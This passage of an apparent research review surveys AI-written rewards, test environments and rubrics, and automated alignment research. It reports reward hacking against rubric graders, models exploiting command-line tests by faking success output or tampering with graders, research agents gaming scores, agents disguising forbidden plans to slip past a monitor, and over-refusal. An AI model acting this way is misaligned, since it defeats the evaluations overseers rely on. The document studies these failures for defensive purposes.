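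Errors varied widely around these averages, depending on the robot and scene. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.21 on one collection of videos to 1.37 on another. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5, even though they are newer. All these general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. GPT-5's accuracy could also differ in RDA, which gives its judge reward values as well as images.

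Most of the benchmark's failures are artificial. The team took videos of successful demonstrations and either changed the instruction, so the robot appeared to do the wrong thing, or cut the video short. An automatic check removed doubtful examples, and the people who verified the rest could read GPT-5 mini's reasoning about each label. This may have helped GPT-5 mini rank second, with an error of 0.69. The benchmark also includes 1,000 videos of ordinary robot trials with progress scores from human evaluators. GPT-5 mini's error was 0.86 on these videos and GPT-5's was 1.03, so natural failures seem harder to judge than artificial ones.

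Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then trained a real robot arm using judges' scores as the reward, whereas in RDA the judge only chooses among finished policies.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 50% and 75% could be chance, but the difference between 10% and 75% is too large for that. On both tasks, the policy trained with the more accurate judge also did better. This matches the team's simulations, where a judge's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it correlated at 0.83.

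Three of Gemini's errors are simple enough for almost anyone to spot.

- The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5.
- The robot pulled the drawer open. Gemini gave it 2.
- The robot held the toy monkey above the towel without putting it down. Gemini gave it 5.

When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the failed drawer attempt, it identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. But it also described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box, neither of which the video clearly shows. Its description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper apparently ready to grasp. The team suggests that in the failed attempt Gemini fills in a typical sequence of events instead of following what happens.

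A policy can learn to exploit errors like these. If a judge gives full marks for a toy held above a towel, the robot gets no extra reward for letting go. The average error doesn't show how often this will happen, because it counts random and repeatable misjudgements alike.

### Comparing instead of scoring

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* has its judge compare policies in pairs, which may be easier for it. The trainee drives a car in a realistic racing game. After each round of training, GPT-4.1 receives video and recorded driving data for every pair of new policies and picks the better driver in each. Eight policies, for example, would take 28 comparisons. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model uses these choices to rank the policies, giving each a strength so that the odds of one beating another depend on the ratio of their strengths. One of the paper's authors then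 gives written feedback on the top-ranked policy only.

The system also uses the judge's past choices to decide which new rewards are worth training on. It takes pairs of earlier driving clips and checks whether a candidate reward gives more points to the clip that GPT-4.1 preferred:

agreement score = 2 × (share of pairs on which they agree) − 1

A reward that agrees on 90% of pairs scores 0.8, and one that agrees on half scores 0. The system trains only on the rewards with the highest scores. This saves a lot of computing, since a full training run takes about ten days and even the shortened runs in the search take about two. But a mistake by the judge can affect later rounds. If GPT-4.1 wrongly prefers some driving habit, later rewards that discourage the habit are less likely to reach training, and the person reviewing the winners may never see the alternative.

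The design relies on the hypothesis that current models can tell good behaviour from bad as well as people can. RoboReward's results count against this for single videos of robot arms, though choosing the better of two drivers may be easier. The finished system produced drivers competitive with GT Sophy, an agent that outraces top human players and whose reward took experts a long time to refine. Finishing position in a race is a good check because the search never used it. But the system combines GPT-4.1's choices with a person's feedback, so its success doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 judges on its own.

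### Which exploits get caught

The exploits that people caught in these experiments were large and easy to see, such as a hip dragging along the ground. GPT-5 caught a similar one, the torso push, but it also had reward values to help it. Gemini's mistakes involved a small gap or a single decisive moment, which in many tasks is the only difference between success and failure.

Rare exploits are hard for any inspector to catch. If a policy misbehaves in one rollout out of ten, an inspector who watches three rollouts has a 73% chance of missing it. Brief exploits are hard to catch from still images alone. RDA's judge gets 20 images per query, and a humanoid rollout can last 500 steps, so evenly spaced images would be about 25 steps apart. Abrupt commands like those the Stanford students counted as jerk violations could easily fall between them.

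Reading the reward code can reveal other faults, such as a contact score that doesn't require contact. Reading code takes more skill than watching a video, though, and an unfamiliar reward isn't necessarily bad, since Eureka's best rewards often correlated only weakly with human ones. Neither video nor code shows the forces in a robot's joints or the wear on its motors. DrEureka had to measure torque at the real robot's hips to confirm that some policies were straining them.

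The example at the end of the previous section assumed an inspector who catches nine exploits in ten. Neither RDA's experiments nor RoboReward's benchmark measures the actual rate. RoboReward's videos show demonstrations and ordinary trials, and none comes from a policy trained against the judge being tested. The same is true of the labelled examples that ENPIRE's agents used to build detectors for real robots.

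Researchers could measure the catch rate by training some policies on rewards with known exploits, mixing their videos with videos of policies that don't exploit their rewards, and counting how many exploits people and judges find. They would need to repeat the count after training policies against the judge for longer, because the rate could fall as training reinforces the exploits the judge misses.

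## AI-written environments, tests and rubrics for training language models

When the trainee is a language model, the designer model writes programs that generate problems, imitation websites, tests of finished work, and rubrics for answers that no program can check. The same verifier usually provides the reward and measures success, so most safeguards are checks on the designer model's output before training begins.

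### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a single model both design training environments and train on them. In their system, EvoEnv, the model writes whole environments instead of single problems. Each environment is a short Python program that can supply as many new problems as training needs. The program generates a random problem, computes the answer, puts the problem into words, and scores a reply. The simplest example generates a list of random numbers, sorts them with Python's built-in function, and gives full reward to a reply containing the same sorted list.

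The model starts with ten environments that the researchers supplied. At each training step, it writes new ones and solves problems from those already in use. A new environment must pass four checks.

1. Mechanical tests confirm that the program runs, that its problems vary, and that its scorer accepts the program's own answer but rejects altered or malformed ones.
2. The model reviews the code three times, with sample problems at hand, looking for a mismatch between what the prompt asks and what the program computes. A single objection keeps the environment out.
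3. The model attempts up to eight sample problems. It must solve at least one and fail at least one.
4. The system compares the environment with earlier ones and rejects near-copies.

In 100 steps, one model wrote up to 12,800 candidates, and 840 got in.

The model also earns reward for writing environments. The reward depends on the mechanical tests, novelty and difficulty, and is highest for environments that the model solves about 30% of the time. The review does not affect this reward, so the model gains nothing by learning to write code that its reviewer approves.

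Shi and colleagues compared EvoEnv with three other ways of training, using eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Further training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Fixed set of mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Fixed environments written by people | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| Model's own problems, with answers decided by its own votes | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
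| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Thinking was already strong for its size, but training on either fixed set made it worse. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sets running out of problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, after which more training can narrow its abilities. EvoEnv kept the problems hard. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the new environments became more difficult, while its accuracy on 50 environments it had never trained on rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. With a fixed set, that accuracy stayed near 72%.

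The gain of 2.4 points on Qwen3-4B-Thinking is small, and over 60% of it comes from three benchmarks that the researchers ran only once. The better evidence is that EvoEnv was the only method to improve all three models.

### Setting a problem and solving it

EvoEnv depends on problems that are harder to solve than to set and check. Suppose the problem is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. The program picks a few numbers, adds them up to get the target, and mixes in others. With 16 numbers in the list, there are 65,535 possible selections, and the trainee has to find one that works. To check the reply, the program only has to add up its numbers and confirm that they come from the list.

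Other problems are easy to solve with a program but error-prone to solve in words. For example, a short loop can compute the thousandth term of a sequence, but a language model reasoning in words has to get every step right. In both cases, a model can write a correct verifier for problems it often gets wrong, and the verifier stays useful as the model improves.

The gap is in carrying out a procedure, though, rather than in understanding the task. A model that misunderstands the task will write the misunderstanding into the prompt, the reference answer or both. Shi and colleagues argue that the trainee can't close the gap by gaming the verifier, because the verifier is frozen code. Freezing the code stops the trainee from changing the scoring, but the trainee can still exploit a mistake that was there from the start.

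Such mistakes were common. Shi and colleagues took 79 environments that had passed every mechanical test and asked GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, to review them. It found bugs in 35 (44%). A single review by the 4-billion-parameter model caught only about a third of these, but three reviews with the one-objection rule caught 88%. About one in eleven of the environments that passed the three reviews was still faulty, by GPT-5.4's judgement. The small model often missed faults that span two parts of a program, such as when a value that the answer depends on is missing from the prompt.

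Shi and colleagues expect the difficulty check to remove the remaining faulty environments, but it removes only those that the model always or never solves. A program that computes the wrong answer for some of its problems can therefore pass. Training probably worked anyway because the faults were scattered over hundreds of different programs and didn't reward any one habit. A fault that the designer model repeated in many environments would be more dangerous.

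### Letting the trainee plan its next stage

A model can also shape its training without writing any code. In *Trainee-to-Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to plan collision-free routes for several agents on a grid full of holes. After each stage of training, the model received a summary of its successes and failures and proposed environment settings for the next stage. The puzzle's rules and the route-checking program stayed the same, so the model controlled only the environment, as GPT-4o did when it wrote obstacle courses for Eurekaverse.

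| Share of valid plans | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Trained with random settings | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Trained with settings it chose | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model | 46.2% | 27.0% | 13.5% |

Training with random settings produced between two-thirds and four-fifths of the improvement. The model's own choices added the rest, which was enough to put it ahead of Kimi-K2.5 on the three-agent puzzles. The model had trained only on two-agent boards, so it had not simply practised the test.

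The partly trained model also chose better settings than the original Qwen3-4B. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning the task had made the model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses. They also found that good proposals drew on evidence of failures and kept the settings that already worked. Eureka's GPT-4 similarly relied on training summaries, but here the model being trained reads summaries of its own training.

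### Websites where the task can't be done

An imitation shop or bank website has more parts than a grid puzzle, and its pages, links, forms and database must all be consistent with one another. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had language models generate 500 websites with 6,842 tasks, and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible, meaning that some sequence of actions within a length limit would satisfy the test for success.

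The sites had four kinds of defects: dead links, invalid or placeholder text in fields, facts that differed between pages (such as two prices for one product), and missing buttons or steps that the task needed. Missing steps were less common than the other defects but the most likely to make a task impossible.

Simple rules that check links and database entries raised the share of tasks that were possible to only 53.2%. One review by GPT-4 raised it to 70.4%, and a majority vote over five reviews raised it to 79.6%. Zhang and colleagues combined the rules with a separate reviewer for each kind of defect, repaired what they found, and checked again. Three rounds of repair brought the share to 90.7%. The finished process reached 94.8% and took about 18 minutes per site. People who tried the tasks completed 36.9% of them on the raw sites and 91.4% on the repaired ones.

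To find out what each check contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained a policy on the resulting sites.

| Check removed | Possible tasks | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Missing steps and controls | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| Invalid or placeholder content | 80.4% | 44.9% |
| Contradictions between pages | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Database updates during use | 93.9% | 48.1% |

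A feasibility test misses the problem shown in the last row. When the policy submits an order or changes a profile, a language model proposes the change to the database, and a program checks it against fixed rules. Without this check, nearly all tasks were still feasible, but the share of updates that left the database in an invalid state rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. The policy then learned from a site that sometimes responded wrongly to correct actions, and its success rate fell by more than ten percentage points.

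The trained policy was a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters, so a large language model may handle broken sites better or worse. A task can also be completable but have the wrong test. The automatic check looks for actions that satisfy the test, so it would pass a task whose test doesn't match its instruction.

### Rubrics and the reward for paraphrasing

None of this helps when no program can check whether an answer is good and a model has to grade it against a rubric instead. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had models write rubrics for research plans, using 20,000 training examples drawn from scientific papers.

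Earlier datasets often took the question and the grading criteria from the same part of a paper. For example, a question might ask how to train a model with less memory while keeping its accuracy, and one criterion might be that the plan should preserve accuracy. The model being trained can earn that point by repeating the question. Wang and colleagues asked a language model which criteria someone could infer from the question alone, and it picked out between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria, depending on the dataset.

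PaperGym draws the question and the reference answer from different parts of a paper. A model first sorts the paper's content into goal, background, method and experimental design. The question comes from the goal and background, and the reference answer comes from the method and experimental design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then proposes criteria, some from the question alone and some from the question and reference answer together, and keeps the ten most important. Only 3.7% of the resulting criteria could be inferred from the question, according to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same model that wrote them.

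Training uses each rubric twice. The model first learns to imitate what it would write if it could see the rubric, then trains with the rubric score as its reward. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.7 to 38.6. In a separate comparison of small models, an AI judge preferred the one trained on PaperGym 58.1% of the time, one trained the same way on an older rubric dataset 28.2% of the time, and the untrained model 13.7% of the time. The datasets differ in more than leakage, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separation contributed.

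When a small model wrote the rubrics instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score on one of the benchmarks fell from 14.2 to 12.2. But all the evidence of improvement comes from AI judges, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the rubrics and scored the five benchmarks.

### When the trainee learns the grader's habits

During training, a frozen copy of the 8-billion-parameter model graded the plans. It agreed with Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, on nearly 80% of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model trains for longer against a grader of roughly that accuracy.

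They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with one of two graders. The weak one was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as the reference. They are not human experts, though their agreement with human graders on similar questions was about as high as the agreement between the humans. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria for which the trainee had just begun to earn credit, and calculated:

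exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credits were undeserved. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced the same pattern on the medical questions.

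An exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise when genuine improvement slows while undeserved credits continue at the same pace. But the model trained with the weak grader also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

The graders mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, counted claims that the answer only implied, and accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The strong grader made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

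Even with a good grader, training can go wrong if the rubric is incomplete. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the rubric-based grader preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Criteria that could be met by including something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer-winded and less accurate. Eureka's test for pouring water had a similar gap.

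Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They showed the trainee the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the point where the reference judges' scores peaked, while the weak grader's scores kept rising. The method uses the rubric's text as a second source of information about what the grader should reward, so it can expose a grader that misreads the rubric but can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

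Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge and tested whether an AI agent could find the point in the training logs where exploitation began. Researchers have not yet run a similar test with videos of robots.

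### Judging what an agent did

Agents that operate software leave a record of their actions, so a verifier can check those actions instead of relying on a judge's overall impression. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built such a verifier for a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendars, shopping and taxis. People wrote the tasks and listed the actions each one requires, such as sending a particular message. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the underlying platform, explains that the verifier compares only the actions that change something with those on the list, so the agent can search and read as much as it likes. The verifier requires an exact match for details such as identification numbers, uses a language model to judge free text, and checks order and timing.

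Froger and colleagues tested this verifier on 450 human-labelled attempts and compared it with a language model that judged each attempt as a whole.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Share of reported successes that were real | Share of real successes it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Comparison with listed actions | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that the language model alone passed roughly a third of the failed attempts. If it had supplied the reward in training, nearly half of the rewarded attempts would have been failures. That is close to the share of exploits at which correctness declined from the start in Moya and colleagues' simulation. The judge's mistakes may be harder to repeat on purpose than those exploits, but a model in training has many chances to learn which ones recur. The better verifier still uses a language model for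 free text, and Froger and colleagues added checks against hacking to that part.

### Attacking the tests before the trainee does

Even tests written as code are often open to exploits. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. They told three leading models to pass the tests without doing the work, and didn't show them the test code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal Bench 2.0, which AI companies use widely, they succeeded on 47 of 89. Broadly, the models either faked the signs of success that a test looked for, such as an expected piece of text, or interfered with the programs that the test relied on.

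A language model decided which passes were exploits, and people who checked the first 49 exploitable tasks found no false alarms. The audit tested what models can do when told to cheat, so it doesn't show how often they would cheat unprompted. But reinforcement learning can produce the same exploits without any instruction if the model being trained finds them and they earn reward. Zeng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by Anthropic as evidence that exploitable environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment.

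They then tried to repair such tests automatically using GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those later run against the tests. The system first moves grading to a separate sandbox and copies over only the files that the task should produce. It then runs a loop of up to 15 rounds.

1. An attacking model reads the test code and tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts.
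2. If it succeeds, a fixing model studies the exploit and changes the test, the environment or the list of files that cross into the sandbox.
3. A reviewer checks that the change hasn't weakened or altered the task.
4. The system runs the new test on a collection of legitimate solutions, and all of them must pass.
5. Another model solves the task from scratch without seeing the test. If its solution fails, the fixing model has to try again.

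Access to the test code makes up for the attacking model's weakness. When that model lacked access, the repaired tests were about twice as easy for stronger models to exploit. The table gives results for one of the stronger models, Claude Opus 5, on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| State of the tests | Honest attempts that pass | Exploits, test code hidden | Exploits, test code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
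| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Grading in a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Single repair based on up to 15 exploits | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Full loop without steps 3 to 5 | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The full loop cut successful exploits from 69.9% to 12.1% of attempts, while the pass rate for honest attempts fell by 1.9 points. Without the checks on each repair, exploits succeeded even less often, but the pass rate for honest attempts fell by 22 points. The fixing model can always stop an exploit by making the test stricter, so a low exploit rate is a good sign only if honest attempts still pass.

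The fall in the pass rate is only a rough measure of wrongly rejected solutions, since honest attempts can also fail because they are wrong. The honest pass rate fell further on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. Opus 5's exploit rate with the test code hidden fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and its honest pass rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell by eight points.

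One case shows why running old solutions isn't enough to check a repaired test. The task was to build a program that classifies images. All 11 stored solutions passed the repaired test, but a new one failed because it needed a file that the repair no longer copied into the sandbox. The fixing model added that file to the list of files to copy and kept its defence against the exploit.

Another task was to write a faster program for a graphics chip. The attacking model's first three exploits targeted the test's saved answers and its reference program. After repairs blocked these, the model wrote a program that returned correct results when the test checked them and zeros when the test measured speed. The fourth repair made the test check results during the speed measurement too. The model's next program computed the result once and reused it, which worked because the test kept supplying the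 same input. The fifth repair made the test supply a new input each time. A single round of attack and repair would have fixed only the first fault.

The loop cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, excluding some unmetered calls. That is under 1% of the $200 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the low end of a task's price. Cost is therefore no reason to skip the loop, but the repaired tests aren't safe. Opus 5 could still exploit 71.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks at least once in three attempts when it could see the test code. With the code hidden, it failed all three attempts on 68% of the tasks it had previously exploited across three benchmarks. But an exploit that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, and a model in training makes far more than three attempts. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the repaired tests.

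### Which checks have a robot equivalent

| What the check asks | Language-model training | Closest equivalent for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program run? | EvoEnv's mechanical tests | Eureka drops rewards that crash |
| Is the task possible? | Zhang and colleagues' search for actions that work | RoboUniverse-10K reruns a working controller |
| Does the verifier agree with people? | Froger and colleagues' 450 labelled attempts | ENPIRE's labelled successes and failures |
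| Do other valid solutions pass? | Stored solutions and a fresh solver | RoboUniverse-10K's second agent tries alternatives |
| Can an attacker fool the test? | Zeng and colleagues' attacking model | Only in part: agents try to break the simulation in Gym-Anything for Robotics |
| Does the skill work outside training? | Existing benchmarks | Trials on a real robot |
| Is the result any good? | AI judges, sometimes compared with people | People watching the robot |

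The checks in the first four rows carry over well, and some are easier to run in software. A program can rerun every stored solution after each repair with repeatable results, whereas a real robot's attempts vary. Language-model research is ahead of robotics in attacking its own tests. It also needs to do this more, because an agent at a command line may be able to alter the files or programs that determine its grade. A robot policy can only move the robot, so a separate sandbox would add no protection. An attacking model would still be useful for robots, because it could search for movements that fool a camera-based detector before a policy learns them.

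Robots have the advantage in the last two rows. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for building environments and concludes that checks of correctness are well established, but that few researchers study fidelity, or how closely an environment matches what it imitates. The first conclusion is generous, given how many tests Zeng and colleagues' models gamed. Roboticists can test fidelity directly by counting successes on the real robot after training in a simulated copy, as in the gear-insertion experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested their web policy on existing benchmarks, which are themselves imitations of websites.

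A research plan is even harder to check. Anyone can spot a robot kicking a package, but it takes an expert to see that an experiment has the wrong control group, and the fault can be easy to miss in a fluent plan. Carrying out the research would be the equivalent of a trial on a real robot, but Wang, Lu and colleagues had AI judges score the plans instead.

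## AI agents that design training methods for other models

The designer models in the last section wrote environments, tests and rubrics. In two studies that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents chose the data and the training method, trained a model, read a score and tried again. This is the closest language-model research has come to the robot loop. As in Eureka, the model being trained learns from one objective, and a separate score supplied by people determines which attempt was best.

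### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisors. The weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and the task is to train a stronger model on these labels so that it outperforms the weak one.

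In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

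Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that produces a student with 70% accuracy then scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model access. The gap is large, though the comparison was uneven because the people only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent and combine methods.

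Each agent worked in its own sandbox without the correct labels. It sent predictions to a server, which returned a score, and it shared findings and code with the other agents. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Li and colleagues built a rule into ARBO to prevent this kind of convergence. Imposing a fixed workflow also hurt progress, because agents free to choose their own steps would test an idea with little compute before committing to a full training run.

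One method, which scored 0.78, works as follows.

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies.
2. Estimate how far to trust the teacher's label on each example, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the two opinions into a probability for each label, and train the student on these probabilities.
4. Repeat the estimate and the training with the improved student's opinions.

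### Trying the methods elsewhere

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test-set score that reached 0.97 both guided their search and measured its result, as F did in Eureka. Better evidence comes from applying the two best methods to new tasks, judging whether mathematics answers and pieces of code were correct. Wen and colleagues allowed the methods' settings to change for each task, but not the methods themselves. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much poorer there.

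They also tried the 0.78 method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because the team had tried only the simplest way of asking for them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the method used in this test the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78. The test therefore doesn't show how the top method would perform at that scale.

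### High scores without a teacher

The score depends on the accuracy of the student's answers, whether or not the student learned them from the teacher. On the code task, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. This gives correct answers but doesn't help with the problem the task represents, in which nobody can look up the answer. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student always choose it. Eureka's kettle task had a similar gap between the score and the intended goal.

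Other agents exploited the scoring process. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others worked out correct labels by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. The team disqualified the entries it caught and ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to exploit.

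Unlike GPT-4 in Eureka, these designer models went looking for exploits themselves, and they could reason about how the score worked.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several measures for each problem. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

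Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that work on every benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that makes no progress on even one benchmark scores zero. The best methods scored from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking.

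For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also hid from the agents one benchmark that tested the same kind of behaviour in a new setting. On this benchmark, the top-scoring method for each failure improved on the untrained model. The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen methods on larger models and with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and graded the responses. The methods reduced bad behaviour in almost all of these audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

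The team compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write down each idea and could not revise it after a test. The agents' best method outperformed the researchers' ideas on all seven failures that the researchers tackled. Anthropic's own summary reports an average result on deception of 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages six human ideas. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. As with Eureka and its expert rewards, much of the advantage came from being able to test about 150 candidates.

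### Why one benchmark was not enough

When agents tried to raise scores on a single benchmark, the gains mostly did not carry over to others. In one experiment on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark that guided the search. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9%). Three larger runs on jailbreaks produced almost no average gain on other benchmarks.

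Using several benchmarks avoided the worst of this, but the highest-scoring methods still brought little extra safety. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
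| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Goodhart pressure would produce this pattern, but four methods per failure are too few to rule out other explanations. The small models may have had little room left to improve, or progress may have continued too slowly for the audits to detect.

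The side effects are easier to interpret. In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, using Petri to score their attempts. The highest-scoring attempt got 48.0, but its model refused too many harmless requests and failed a check that the researchers had set up in advance. The best attempt to pass the check got 21.6. Without the check, the loop would have chosen a model that was safer partly because it was less helpful. The winner only just passed, and on a model with 72 billion parameters its margin was 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

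The main experiments had a similar problem with general ability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. The instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores on this test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if they all were, some scores should have gone up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability was unchanged.

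### Cheating and what the monitor could miss

An Opus 4.8 monitor read each method's code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or a stronger model's answers. After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' records, including their reasoning, in pieces and scored how suspicious each piece was. Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious runs in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those 39.

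- In 26 runs, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
- In 8, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitor by disguising it.

None of these attempts became a reported result. Only one reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its plans to cheat in its reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models. The agents were also not trying hard to avoid detection. Some cheating may not need a plan. The agents knew the names of the public benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 had probably seen examples from them in training, so it could imitate their format without mentioning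 it. The same model also did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so it could have missed the same problem at all three steps. As with robot videos, planting known cheats in the records would show how many the monitor catches.

### Training a stronger Claude

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten failures in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method.

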